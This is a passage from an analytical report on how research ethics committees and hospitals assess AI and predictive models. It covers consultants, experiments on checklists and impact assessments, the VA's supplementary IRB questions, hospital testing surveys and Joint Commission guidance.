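When the problem is a lack of knowledge, a committee can bring in outside experts. An IRB may invite consultants on issues beyond its members' expertise, but consultants cannot vote, so the board could approve a study even if a consultant said the model's validation was worthless. Most boards would presumably hesitate to do that, so a good consultant has some influence even without a vote.

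A technical member has a vote, but the bigger advantage is probably that they can see every application that comes to the full board, including one that mentions the model only briefly. Other members can also learn from a specialist. One study that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed found that bioethicists on boards were popular with the other members and taught them during protocol review. A statistician might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

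Few people have the right skills and are willing to do committee work. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops called it "thankless" and warned that those few risk being overloaded. One person also can't cover the whole field. For example, an expert on medical images may have little useful to say about a chatbot for teenagers.

A standing specialist subcommittee divides the work among several people and sees enough similar projects to recognise a suspiciously good result. In the United States it would normally advise the main board, because the board can refuse a study only by a vote at a full meeting. Some universities create separate committees for different fields. Stahl and colleagues describe four at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, including one for computer and information sciences. A central committee of their chairs and vice-chairs handles complex or controversial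 projects that cross fields. Stanford instead uses a single faculty panel from mixed disciplines to review grant proposals.

Specialists can also dominate a review. Some studies in the scoping review reported that members with scientific expertise overpowered discussion and that boards were unsure how scientific review related to ethical review. If a subcommittee reports that a model is accurate, the main board may treat the ethical question as settled, even if patients never agreed to its use.

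An expert who reads only the questionnaire still has only the developers' account, but can ask better follow-up questions. In the earlier case of overlapping training and test data, a specialist would know to ask how the team divided the records and whether scans of the same patient could have ended up in both sets. Developers who had made the mistake in good faith would then probably find it, though any who were hiding it could lie.

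### Whether consultants change decisions

Boards that use outside experts find them helpful, according to Tumilty and colleagues, but little research shows how often boards use them. A board may also find a consultant's explanation of a method helpful and still vote as it would have without it. The 38 studies consist of 19 surveys, 13 interview studies, five case studies and one writing exercise, and few examine how membership affects decisions.

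Some evidence suggests that using consultants regularly is practical. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (2014) describes a committee at a Thai faculty of tropical medicine with 28 members on two panels. On average, it called on outside reviewers or consultants for three clinical studies and one non-clinical study a month. These figures long predate the current wave of AI projects and don't show whether the advice improved the committee's decisions.

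Researchers could directly test what consultants add by giving similar committees the same applications, some with planted defects, and providing only half of the committees with a consultant. They could then compare detection rates and false alarms. A single board could run a much simpler check by recording a provisional decision before opening the consultant's report and comparing it with the final one. After a year, the board would know how often consultants changed its mind, but not how often the consultants were right.

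### Who decides that an expert is needed

Under the US rule, the board decides whether to call a consultant, but its members may not know enough to recognise that they need one. Suppose the lay readers in the earlier example, who flagged three of the ten defective systems, send only the systems they flag to a consultant who recognises eight defects in every ten. On average, the consultant would catch 2.4 of the ten defective systems, compared with eight if the consultant reviewed every system.

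Few boards could send every project to a specialist. A fixed rule is a reasonable compromise. For instance, a board could refer every project in which a model's output can affect a participant's care, whether or not any member is worried. Members would then not need to spot a technical problem before asking for technical help. The rule would still depend on projects being classified correctly. On forms like the University of Michigan's, the applicant supplies the classification, so office staff would have to check it against the protocol.

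Consultants also take time to find. Committee offices told Haule and colleagues that coordinating external reviewers added to their work, and that AI protocols piled up when the reviewers weren't available. Ferretti and colleagues also note that consulting independent experts, the traditional remedy, is not always practical. Some US institutions try to find gaps in their members' expertise in advance, which helps if the people checking know which skills to look for. In *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* (Kusterbeck, 2026), the director of Virginia Commonwealth University's programme for protecting research participants says, "We revisit our roster annually".

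### When the expert is a colleague

A university may have only a few people who build clinical prediction models. The person best able to judge a new model may have written papers with its developers or be competing with them for the same grant. A friendly expert is likely to catch fewer problems, and a rival may flag problems that don't exist.

IRBs had this problem well before AI. Klitzman (2011), in *Members of the Same Club*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of US boards for about two hours each. Members sometimes wanted to help the researchers whose work they reviewed, and sometimes competed with them. Many of the conflicts of interest were what Klitzman calls "indirect financial", meaning that a member's colleagues or institution stood to gain or lose money. Boards varied in whether members with a conflict watched the discussion, joined in or voted, and individuals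 often judged for themselves whether to withdraw.

The federal rule is stricter than some of that practice. A member with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review except to provide information that the board requests. The rule covers only members, so a board needs its own policy for consultants. The exception could be useful for AI projects, since a specialist who knows the developers could explain what a performance measure means and leave before the board decides whether the result is good enough. But a non-technical committee would struggle to tell if the explanation was slanted, and it may have nobody else to ask.

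Borrowing an expert from another institution avoids some of this. Several studies in the scoping review recommended that boards collaborate more, which could include lending each other members. An outsider is less likely to owe the developers a favour, but could be a rival. Outside auditors can have a different conflict if the developer pays them. At the least, a board could ask every consultant to declare joint papers, shared grants and company ties in writing, so it doesn't rely on experts to notice their own conflicts.

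### AI assistants for committees

*Chat-IRB?* (2025) proposes that committees use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help with reviews. The models would be tuned on writing about IRBs and on an institution's own records, and would look up current rules. They could screen applications before the meeting, do a preliminary analysis, check for inconsistencies and support the board's decision. The paper acknowledges that reviewers might rely on them too much.

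Checking consistency looks like the safest of these uses, because a member can confirm a contradiction by reading the two passages. It may also be increasingly necessary, since boards have begun to receive protocols that AI tools wrote at least in part. Thomas Harter, who chairs an IRB at a Wisconsin health system, says in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* that reviewers now ask, "Who wrote this?"

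An assistant could also suggest questions a specialist would ask, such as how the developers divided patients between training and testing. Lay members could forward such a question without being able to answer it, but they would still need someone to judge the reply. If they let the same software judge it, they have no easy way to notice when the software is wrong.

Few studies have measured such tools. *Assessing the Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Platforms as Institutional Review Board Members* (2024) tested three AI platforms on ten case studies based on the work of IRBs and compared their answers with guidelines for good clinical practice, the standards for running trials on people. Ten cases is a small sample, and current models are far more capable than those of 2024. The study also measured less than its title suggests, because this comparison can show whether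 a tool's answers follow the rules, but not how often it would reach the same decision as a committee or whether it would detect a defective AI system behind a well-written application.

Even a high rate of agreement between an assistant and a committee would be hard to interpret, because an assistant that copies the committee's decisions perfectly will miss every defect the committee misses. An assistant that often disagrees might be better or worse than the committee, and finding out which would require independent tests of the systems.

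## Controlled experiments on checklists and impact assessments

Experiments, unlike surveys, can reveal which defects reviewers miss, provided the researchers already know the system's faults. Most experiments on AI checklists and impact assessments have instead measured how many concerns people list or how good other people judge those concerns to be, which is easier.

A checklist can lead a reviewer to raise more concerns, or better ones, without helping her find defects. Suppose a model that reads chest scans misses 12% of tumours in patients over 70 and 5% in younger patients. After working through a checklist, a reviewer might write that the model "may work less well for some groups". A better concern would be specific and give a reason, such as that the model could miss tumours in older patients because most of the training scans came from younger ones. But she could write either sentence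 about a model with no such fault. She has found the defect only if she would flag this model and pass a similar one that works equally well at all ages.

### How documents steer attention

The oldest of these experiments, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020), tested whether datasheets help people notice ethical problems. Datasheets describe why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and what it is suitable for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed them because machine learning had no standard way to document training data. In Boyd's experiment, machine learning engineers thought aloud while working with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition. Those who had a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those who didn't, and they relied heavily on it to understand the issues.

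Boyd published the experiment in 2021, before the current AI review forms. It is still relevant because the engineers were reading a description of data, which is much of what a committee does. But the engineers were trained to interpret the description, so a lay committee member might get less from it.

Johnson and Heidari studied people filling in impact assessment forms rather than reading them. In March 2023 they put 38 students, all with some knowledge of machine learning, into teams of three or four. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a user representative. In a single 80-minute class, each team worked on one of three forms, from the US CIO Council, Canada's Treasury Board or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed a realistic video-chat agent that users could adapt to any purpose, and the others assessed the same agent as a tool for screening job candidates.

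The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. No team discussed its product without a form, so an hour of discussion alone might have changed just as many minds.

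The differences between the forms are more informative. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody who used another form did. Several who used the US form worried about children, and only that form had a question about people under 18. Discussion alone would not easily explain this pattern, so the forms probably did prompt particular concerns.

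But each student could name only three issues, so a new concern would usually have replaced an old one. The study therefore can't show whether the students' lists became longer or better. It also suggests that committee members who rely on a form may overlook whatever its designers left out. One student who used the Canadian form complained that no question had made the team think about which groups the system might harm most.

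### Developers who think the questions don't concern them

These students had chosen a course on the ethics of AI, but many of the developers who fill in forms at work are less interested. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 22 hours of observed meetings and conversations at a technology organisation that wanted its staff to adopt responsible AI (RAI) practices. A governance team had written templates and training modules and was coaching the data scientists, who mostly ignored the templates. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another immediately answered the researchers' question about risks with "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". One team completed its templates after the fact, only to show clients that it had complied.

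The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they weren't allowed to record. But the behaviour matters to any committee that reads such forms, because "not applicable" may mean that the developers considered a risk and ruled it out, or that they never thought about it.

The researchers then tried to engage reluctant developers with stories. For each participant, an AI model wrote short accounts of the participant's own system harming someone in an unexpected way. In a sample story, maintenance software delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the lift eventually traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The researchers called these "sticky stories" and compared them with plainer AI-written stories of similar length.

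Each of the 29 participants completed two fairness sections of Microsoft's form for a project of their own, the first without stories and the second with either plain or sticky stories.

| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, first section | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent, second section | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed, first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
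| Harms listed, second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Everyone saw the stories second, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second section. That would not explain the gap between the two groups, which remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience and prior interest in the subject. The effect on time and effort therefore looks real, at least for one session with a researcher present.

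The effect on the range of harms is harder to interpret because the researchers used the same published taxonomy to choose the types of harm in the sticky stories and to categorize participants' answers. A participant could therefore score a new category simply by restating the harm in a story. Some clearly did more than that. One had rejected stereotyping as irrelevant to the system, but after reading a story decided that "this could be true" and added harms of that kind.

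Nobody checked whether the participants' systems caused the harms the participants listed. Vivid stories might also draw attention to unlikely harms. In a separate assessment of the stories, which relied mainly on an AI model as judge, the researchers counted 89% of the sticky stories and 98% of the plain ones as relevant to the system. They also noted that some sticky stories were overdramatic.

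Two months later, they contacted 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes to their work, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection. The three who had read plain stories described no concrete changes. Such changes are closer to what a committee wants than a longer list is, but nine replies are too few to show that the stories caused them.

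Real incidents might persuade developers without the need for invented scenarios. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built software that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents and displays the most relevant ones. For an email marketing tool, for example, it selected a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails.

In the user study, 21 people familiar with AI diagrammed their plans for assessing a product's risks. They then explored incidents suggested by the software, generated scenarios and possible safeguards, and could revise their diagrams. They rated their revised plans higher than their original ones on all 11 dimensions, including completeness, clarity and confidence. However, there was no comparison group, and people who have just spent an hour or more improving a plan tend to think it has improved. Participants liked their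 revised plans, but those plans may still have missed the main risk.

Tang and colleagues also report a success rate of 86.2%. This is the share of comparisons in which an AI model, GPT-4o, rated an incident chosen by RiskLens as more relevant than one chosen by matching text alone. The researchers had also used GPT-4o's relevance scores to train RiskLens, so the rate partly measures how well RiskLens learned to match those scores. A human check of 50 comparisons agreed with GPT-4o in 86% of them, which supports the relevance of the incidents but doesn't show that people who read them found more of a product's real risks.

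### From more concerns to better ones

Two experiments also had other people score what the participants wrote. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 participants in total. Each team brainstormed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. Six teams considered a chatbot companion and four considered a system for monitoring patients and allocating kidneys. Half of the teams for each system could use an AI assistant that offered hints, grouped ideas and retrieved related incidents.

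For the chatbot, the teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas in total. The gain was smaller for risks alone (96 against 80). Outside raters, who worked in law or AI engineering, also gave the assisted teams' risks higher average scores for plausibility (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and severity (3.56 against 3.30).

The kidney teams gained less from the assistant. Those with it listed 46 risks and those without it listed 42, and the two sets of risks were almost equally plausible and severe. The paper reports that the assisted teams produced 22% more ideas overall, although the counts in its table imply an increase of 41%. Most of the extra ideas were ways to reduce risks. The assisted teams proposed 59 of these and the others proposed 29.

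These comparisons involve very few teams, with three on each side for the chatbot and two on each side for the kidney system. One talkative or knowledgeable team could account for much of a difference. The workshops used GPT-4.1 in June and July 2025, and a current model might well be more useful on a specialised medical system.

People who assessed the chatbot with the assistant's help also ended up less anxious, more confident in assessing risks, and more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to friends and family, even though they had listed more risks than the other teams and the chatbot had not changed. Seeing possible safeguards may have made the risks feel manageable, which is reasonable if the developers will adopt those safeguards. A committee would be making a mistake if it approved a system because its members had talked through the risks, without checking that the safeguards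 exist. Committees are also often short of time, and one participant observed that team members became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short.

Raters can judge whether a risk sounds plausible, but real defects sometimes sound implausible until someone finds them. They could therefore score an odd but correct concern lower than a familiar one that doesn't apply to the system.

### A short card against a full report

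The other experiment with outside scoring comes closest to the position of a lay committee member, because many participants were members of the public. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a one-page summary of an AI system's uses, data, benefits, risks and safeguards, and compares it with a longer report containing the same kinds of information. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 people chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex and race.

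Each participant read a card about one system and a report about another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera system that reads number plates in the car park. After reading each document, the participant wrote an email for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system. Two researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read. A vague email that could apply to any AI system scored 1, and a specific one with a clear recommendation and varied arguments scored 5.

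| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Members of the public with the card outscored developers with the report, and participants' self-rated AI expertise made no significant difference to the scores. Some of what looks like a lack of expertise among lay committee members may therefore result from a long and badly organised document.

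The size of the effect is less certain. Members of the team that designed the card scored the emails, and they gave higher scores to those that covered risks, data, benefits and safeguards. These are the card's headings, so the card may have helped people write what the scorers were looking for.

The scores also don't measure whether participants made the right decision, because they were free to recommend or reject either system and there was no correct answer. If a card gave a model's accuracy as 97% when the true figure was 85%, a participant who used the false figure well could score 5 for an email recommending the system. Shortening a document can also remove the detail that would have revealed a problem. One developer found the card a little too simple and suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

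### Whether reviewers agree

Researchers can set an upper limit on reviewers' accuracy without knowing which systems are defective, by having several people review the same systems. Suppose two reviewers each decide whether 100 systems have a serious defect, and they disagree about 30. In each disagreement one of them must be wrong, so they have made at least 30 errors in 200 decisions. Their average accuracy can't be higher than 85%, and it may be much lower, because both can be wrong about the systems they agree on.

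Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence, because two reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly and find no problems. Reviewers can also agree by chance. If each flags 20 of the 100 systems at random, they will agree on 68 on average, with both passing 64 and both flagging four. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two reviewers agree on 84 systems, kappa is (84 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

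Trained scorers can agree more closely than that. Two people who coded the participants' comments in the sticky-stories experiment reached a kappa of 0.72, using a codebook of definitions and examples that they refined as they went. An ethics committee usually has only a list of topics, with no guide to what a good answer looks like.

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) is the largest recent study of people applying a classification scheme to AI systems. The researchers built an online questionnaire that helps users classify a system as unacceptable, high, limited or low risk under the EU AI Act, which sets different duties for each level. They tested it with 78 employees of a very large company, watching 11 of them and letting the other 67 work alone.

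In the observed sessions, several participants misread the question about banned uses. They considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of its intended purpose, which often led them to the wrong classification, although an ethics committee might want developers to think about misuse. Others struggled with legal terms such as "safety component", which has different meanings in different EU laws.

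Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them mentioned the question of whether another EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Answering it can require knowledge of 20 separate laws or groups of rules, which few engineers have. Participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, yet only six of the 67 clicked to see the expert's contact details. If committee members behave the same way, an optional consultant could go unused even when they all think having one is a good idea.

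The study identifies questions that people find hard, but it could not show whether two people would put the same system at the same level. Each observed participant classified a different system of their own, and those who worked alone also wrote the description of the system they were assessing. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hanif and colleagues that tested whether people without legal training could classify systems accurately. It gave early evidence that they could, but it used a draft of the law.

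The classroom study had enough teams for some to complete the same form for the same product, which could have allowed a direct comparison. Johnson and Heidari analysed the students' questionnaires instead of comparing the completed forms. One student wrote that assessments of safety and reliability "could vary a lot depending on who fills out" the form.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training course for research ethics committee members, engineers, policymakers and students. Trainees use a checklist to identify problems in a realistic project, then match each problem to one of an EU expert group's seven requirements, such as transparency or human oversight. Trainees in early pilots found the matching difficult. Prégent and Grinbaum accept that the right match depends partly on the evaluator's judgement. For instance, a worry about automated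 reports in healthcare could belong under human oversight or technical robustness.

Disagreement of this kind may be harmless if, for example, two members both notice that nobody checks the automated reports but call the problem different things. It matters more when the label determines what happens next, for example if "technical" problems go to a specialist and "oversight" problems do not. A committee could check how consistent its members are with little effort by asking them to write down their main objections to an application separately before they discuss it.

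The 85% limit applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a model misses more tumours in older patients. Disagreement over a value judgment, such as whether that gap is acceptable, is not necessarily an error.

### Whether anyone found a known defect

In the six experiments on listing or judging concerns, most participants were students, developers or other people who work with AI, and the researchers measured what they noticed, wrote or felt. None of the experiments tested sitting committee members on systems with known defects.

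| Study | Participants | Main measure | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Machine learning engineers | How early and how often they noticed ethical issues | More concerns |
| Johnson and Heidari | 38 students | Top concerns before and after completing a form | Different concerns |
| Nahar and colleagues | 29 AI practitioners | Time spent, and number and range of harms listed | More concerns |
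| Bogucka and colleagues | 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public | Researchers' scores for emails | Better arguments |
| Govers and colleagues | 54 workshop participants | Number of ideas and outside raters' scores | More concerns, and better ones for the chatbot |
| Tang and colleagues | 21 people familiar with AI | Participants' ratings of their own plans | Better plans, in their own opinion |

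Boyd's experiment is probably the closest to a test of detection, because the engineers were given a specific set of training data. In the classroom study and the workshops, participants assessed imagined products, which have no defects to find. Practitioners in the sticky-stories experiment assessed real projects, but nobody tested those projects independently.

Listing more concerns would probably help reviewers find some defects. A reviewer who has never thought about older patients won't ask how the model performs on them, but a good prompt could lead her to request that figure. The experiments give fairly good evidence that prompts change which concerns people raise. They don't show how often reviewers go on to request a test result, or whether they understand it.

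However, a prompt that adds the same concerns to every application will also add false alarms, because almost any concern about bias, privacy or overreliance could apply to almost any AI system. The sticky stories raised the average number of harms from 1.31 to 2.31 per section, and a committee with a fixed meeting length would have to discuss each harm more briefly or leave some out. Stanford's counts of the new issues its faculty panel raised with researchers may also include issues that aren't real defects.

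## Hospital review boards: pilots and records

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated healthcare system, has tried an AI questionnaire with real boards reviewing real studies, which the checklist experiments did not do. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) describes eight questions that the VA added to the usual IRB application and piloted in Washington, Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. The questions are meant for reviewers who aren't experts in AI, so the pilot comes closer than any other study to testing whether such reviewers can use a form to catch real risks. Its published evidence consists of one detailed case, a count of seven studies at one hospital, and favourable comments from reviewers.

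### The eight questions

The questions draw on a 2020 executive order that set out principles for federal agencies' use of AI, such as accuracy, safety and transparency. In shortened form, they are:

1. Is the project developing any AI tools, which includes training or validating one? If so, how do the data represent the population the tool will serve, how will the team reduce statistical bias, and which metrics will show whether the tool is effective?
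2. Where do the data for training or validating any AI tool come from, and how did the team construct the sample?
3. Is the algorithm intended for commercial profit? If so, and if it uses veterans' data, what will veterans get in return?
4. Do the training data come from any large repository that mainly holds veterans' data? If so, how will the tool benefit veterans?
5. How will the team keep veterans' data private and secure during and after the research?
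6. What decisions or recommendations will the AI make for human subjects, how does it reach them, and what are its limitations?
7. Does the consent process tell volunteers about the tool?
8. Will the AI's decisions affect participants? If so, what are the risks, how severe could they be, and does the AI inform human decisions, drive decisions under human oversight, or act alone?

Lay members can assess some of the answers well. Veterans on the board may be the best judges of whether veterans get a fair return when a company profits from their records, and anyone can check the seventh answer by reading the consent form.

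The first, second and sixth questions are harder for them, just as factual questions are on other forms. The team has to list the metrics it will use, but not give any results or name who measured them. That makes sense for a tool that doesn't exist yet, but some studies use a finished product, whose developers should already have test results.

The wording of the first question also lets some projects avoid its follow-up items. A team using a finished commercial tool can truthfully answer that it isn't developing one, and so skip the items on representativeness, bias and metrics. The second question still covers the tool's training data, but researchers who bought the tool may not know where the data came from.

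The mildest category in the eighth question is AI that helps to inform human decisions, and that description could easily reassure readers more than it should. Makridis and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which radiologists who received information from AI models performed no better than those who didn't. A doctor's involvement therefore doesn't guarantee that the doctor will correct the model's mistakes, or even benefit from its correct answers.

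### A lung cancer study with no AI in it

The paper describes one case in detail, which concerned a blood test for lung cancer. A sponsor had developed a "liquid biopsy", which looks for tumour cells in the blood, and wanted to compare it with the standard tissue sample from the lung. If the blood test worked, some patients with suspicious nodules might get an earlier diagnosis without an invasive procedure.

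The names of both the sponsor and the project included "AI", but the board couldn't tell from the protocol whether machine learning had been used in developing the test. Nor was it clear what the sponsor would do with scans from the patients' routine care, including whether it would use machine learning on them to create a new product. The board had to assume that the study involved AI, so its reviewers worked through the supplementary questions and asked the sponsor for specific answers. The board learned that the sponsor had no product or technology that used AI only after several rounds of communication with the sponsor and the local investigators.

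The sponsor withdrew the study from that hospital and took it to another site, where staff used a more detailed intake process based on the same questions. The study eventually closed there too, and Makridis and colleagues give no specific reason. They see the episode as evidence that some companies in the field lack transparency, and suggest that new AI sponsors work with established clinical research organisations, which know what a protocol should contain.

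The case shows that a simple question can expose an unsupported claim. Nobody needs training in machine learning to ask what a project's AI does, or to understand the reply that the project has no AI. The board could also insist on an answer, because the study couldn't start without its approval. It had some reason to believe the answer, since a company with "AI" in its name would be reluctant to admit it had none. However, the admission would also have spared the company further questions about AI.

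But the questions only partly explain this result. The board suspected AI because of the names, and it might not have asked about AI if an equally vague protocol had come from a sponsor with a different name. The reviewers also had to keep asking, and a board with the same form might have approved the study if it had accepted the first reply.

It is also unclear whether to count the case as a detection. A blood test doesn't need AI to work, so the lack of AI was not a defect in the test. The unclear plans for patients' scans were a defect in the protocol, and the board was right to question them. But if the blood test was a good one, its withdrawal was also a loss. Most importantly, the study had no model for the board to evaluate, so the case can't show whether lay reviewers would have noticed a model that missed tumours in some group of patients.

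### What the pilot measured

Makridis and colleagues say in their abstract that they demonstrate the "efficacy in risk mitigation" of using supplementary questions, and that the questions speed up review. The pilot doesn't support claims that strong.

The only numbers come from the Kansas City VA Medical Center. The IRB there had reviewed seven AI-related studies, four of them with the questions. The paper doesn't compare those four with the other three, such as by how many changes the board required. Four studies would be a very small sample even with that comparison. If one AI study in ten had a serious defect, a random set of four would contain no defective study about 66% of the time, so even a board that approved all four would probably not have missed a serious defect.

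The paper also notes that most AI studies reviewed with some version of the questions "have not had controverted review", meaning that the reviews raised no dispute. Those studies may have been sound, or the applicants may have given plausible answers that the boards accepted. A specialist could have examined the approved protocols to find out, but the paper reports no such check, so it has no count of missed defects or false alarms.

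The remaining evidence is mostly testimonials. Vikas Singh, a neurologist who reviews studies for the Kansas City board, said that before the questions arrived "we didn't take a look from an AI perspective". He added that they had "helped us ask the right questions". Another member, in a leadership role, liked having a structured reference for studies with a possible AI component. These comments are decent evidence that the form led some reviewers to consider AI when they previously would not have, but not that its questions were the right ones.

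The claim about speed has similar problems. The paper gives no review times with or without the questions, and the one review it describes took several rounds of communication over a study that turned out not to involve AI. It does report that no investigator had objected to the questions, which suggests that they weren't a great burden.

Three of the nine authors helped design the form, and one of the three worked at the Long Beach hospital, a pilot site. Six of the nine worked at the VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, which also funded the research. An institution has good reason to test its own form, and these ties don't make the account untrue. But the paper doesn't describe how the team collected the comments or whether any were less favourable.

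The VA is unusually well placed to run a better test because it has many hospitals under one administration. It could introduce the questions at randomly chosen sites first and have specialists review every site's AI protocols without seeing the boards' decisions. It could then compare detection rates and false alarms between boards with and without the questions.

### Tools that hospitals use outside research

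Even a well-tested IRB form would miss the many hospital tools that don't count as research. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, gives an example in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. Hospitals used an algorithm to find patients with complex health needs, and it underestimated the future needs of Black patients. No IRB had reviewed it because the hospitals had adopted it for case management. Jackson adds that companies "may or may not be forthcoming" about bias and privacy risks in their products. Makridis and colleagues acknowledge that their questions still need to be adapted for projects outside the IRB system, such as quality improvement.

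Other hospital bodies can review these tools instead. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a federally funded survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic health records, for example to estimate which inpatients are at risk. Of these hospitals, 80% had models from their records system's supplier, 52% had models from other companies, and 50% had built some themselves.

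In the survey, 66% of the hospitals named a dedicated AI committee or task force as accountable for evaluating the models, 60% named heads of departments, and 41% named IT staff, the lowest share for any listed group. The survey doesn't show who sits on the AI committees, so some may be as non-technical as a typical IRB and others may include data scientists.

Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one accountable body, and about a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same financial models. Several checks are better than one if each body does its own, but each may assume that another has tested the model.

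### How many hospitals test their models

The same survey asked hospitals whether they evaluated their predictive models. The table gives shares of the hospitals that used such models.

| Type of evaluation | At least some models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% | 15% |
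| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% | 18% |

A different pair of figures from the 2023 survey has circulated more widely. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals for a study in *Health Affairs*. They found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and only 44% had done so for bias, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. These figures are very close to the table's shares for "all or most models", so the two analyses probably agree and differ mainly in how many models a hospital must have tested to be counted.

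The share of hospitals that test all or most of their models for bias rose by 13 percentage points in a year, but in 2024 more than four in ten hospitals had tested fewer than that, had tested none, or didn't know. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models for bias, a lay committee at the same hospital probably doesn't either.

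These figures are also self-reported. A hospital could count either a careful study of thousands of its own patients or a quick look at a vendor's chart as an evaluation, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two. They also don't show how often an evaluation led a hospital to change or reject a model. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers weighted the results to correct for differences in size, location and similar features, but hospitals that take evaluation seriously may still have been more willing to answer. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept AI among the topics of its latest survey, which should show whether the rise has continued.

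Local testing seems to be least common where it would add the most. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the Minnesota researchers found that testing was more common at hospitals that developed their own tools, had higher profit margins or belonged to larger systems. A hospital that buys a model through its records supplier knows less about how the model works and has more need to test it. The supplier's figures may not hold for the hospital's own patients, as outside researchers found with a sepsis model from the records company Epic. Poorer and independent hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI at all, which limits how many patients their lack of testing affects. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in systems.

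*Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a study in which hospitals with the most robust evaluation practices tended to move more cautiously on generative AI. Their tests may have revealed problems that made them wary, or they may have been more careful to begin with.

### What the Joint Commission recommends

US hospitals now have national guidance on what to ask vendors. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

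Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool for the intended use, how it evaluated bias and for which populations, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The last question suits a lay committee particularly well because members can understand a refusal without any statistics, and a vendor that agrees has committed to producing evidence. The guidance also recommends collecting a model card, a short standard summary of a tool's uses, known risks and limitations.

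It recommends that hospitals check for bias on local data themselves instead of relying only on the vendor, and that they keep monitoring tools after launch. They should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that handle paperwork. They should also report safety events anonymously to an independent organisation that can spot patterns across hospitals. This could help identify rare failures that no single committee would see often enough to recognise.

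The requirements are loose, however. The guidance asks hospitals to identify and address bias only "when possible", and sets no minimum sample size or acceptable error rate. Hospitals may carry out the local checks with the vendor, so the checks may not be independent. The guidance doesn't require a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live cases while staff can't see its output. The person leading the work should have suitable technical expertise, "ideally in AI if available". CHAI said in its announcement that each organisation's policies and local validation could be "flexibly interpreted" to suit its context. This makes the guidance usable by a small rural hospital with no data scientists, but hospitals that follow it can test thoroughly or hardly at all.

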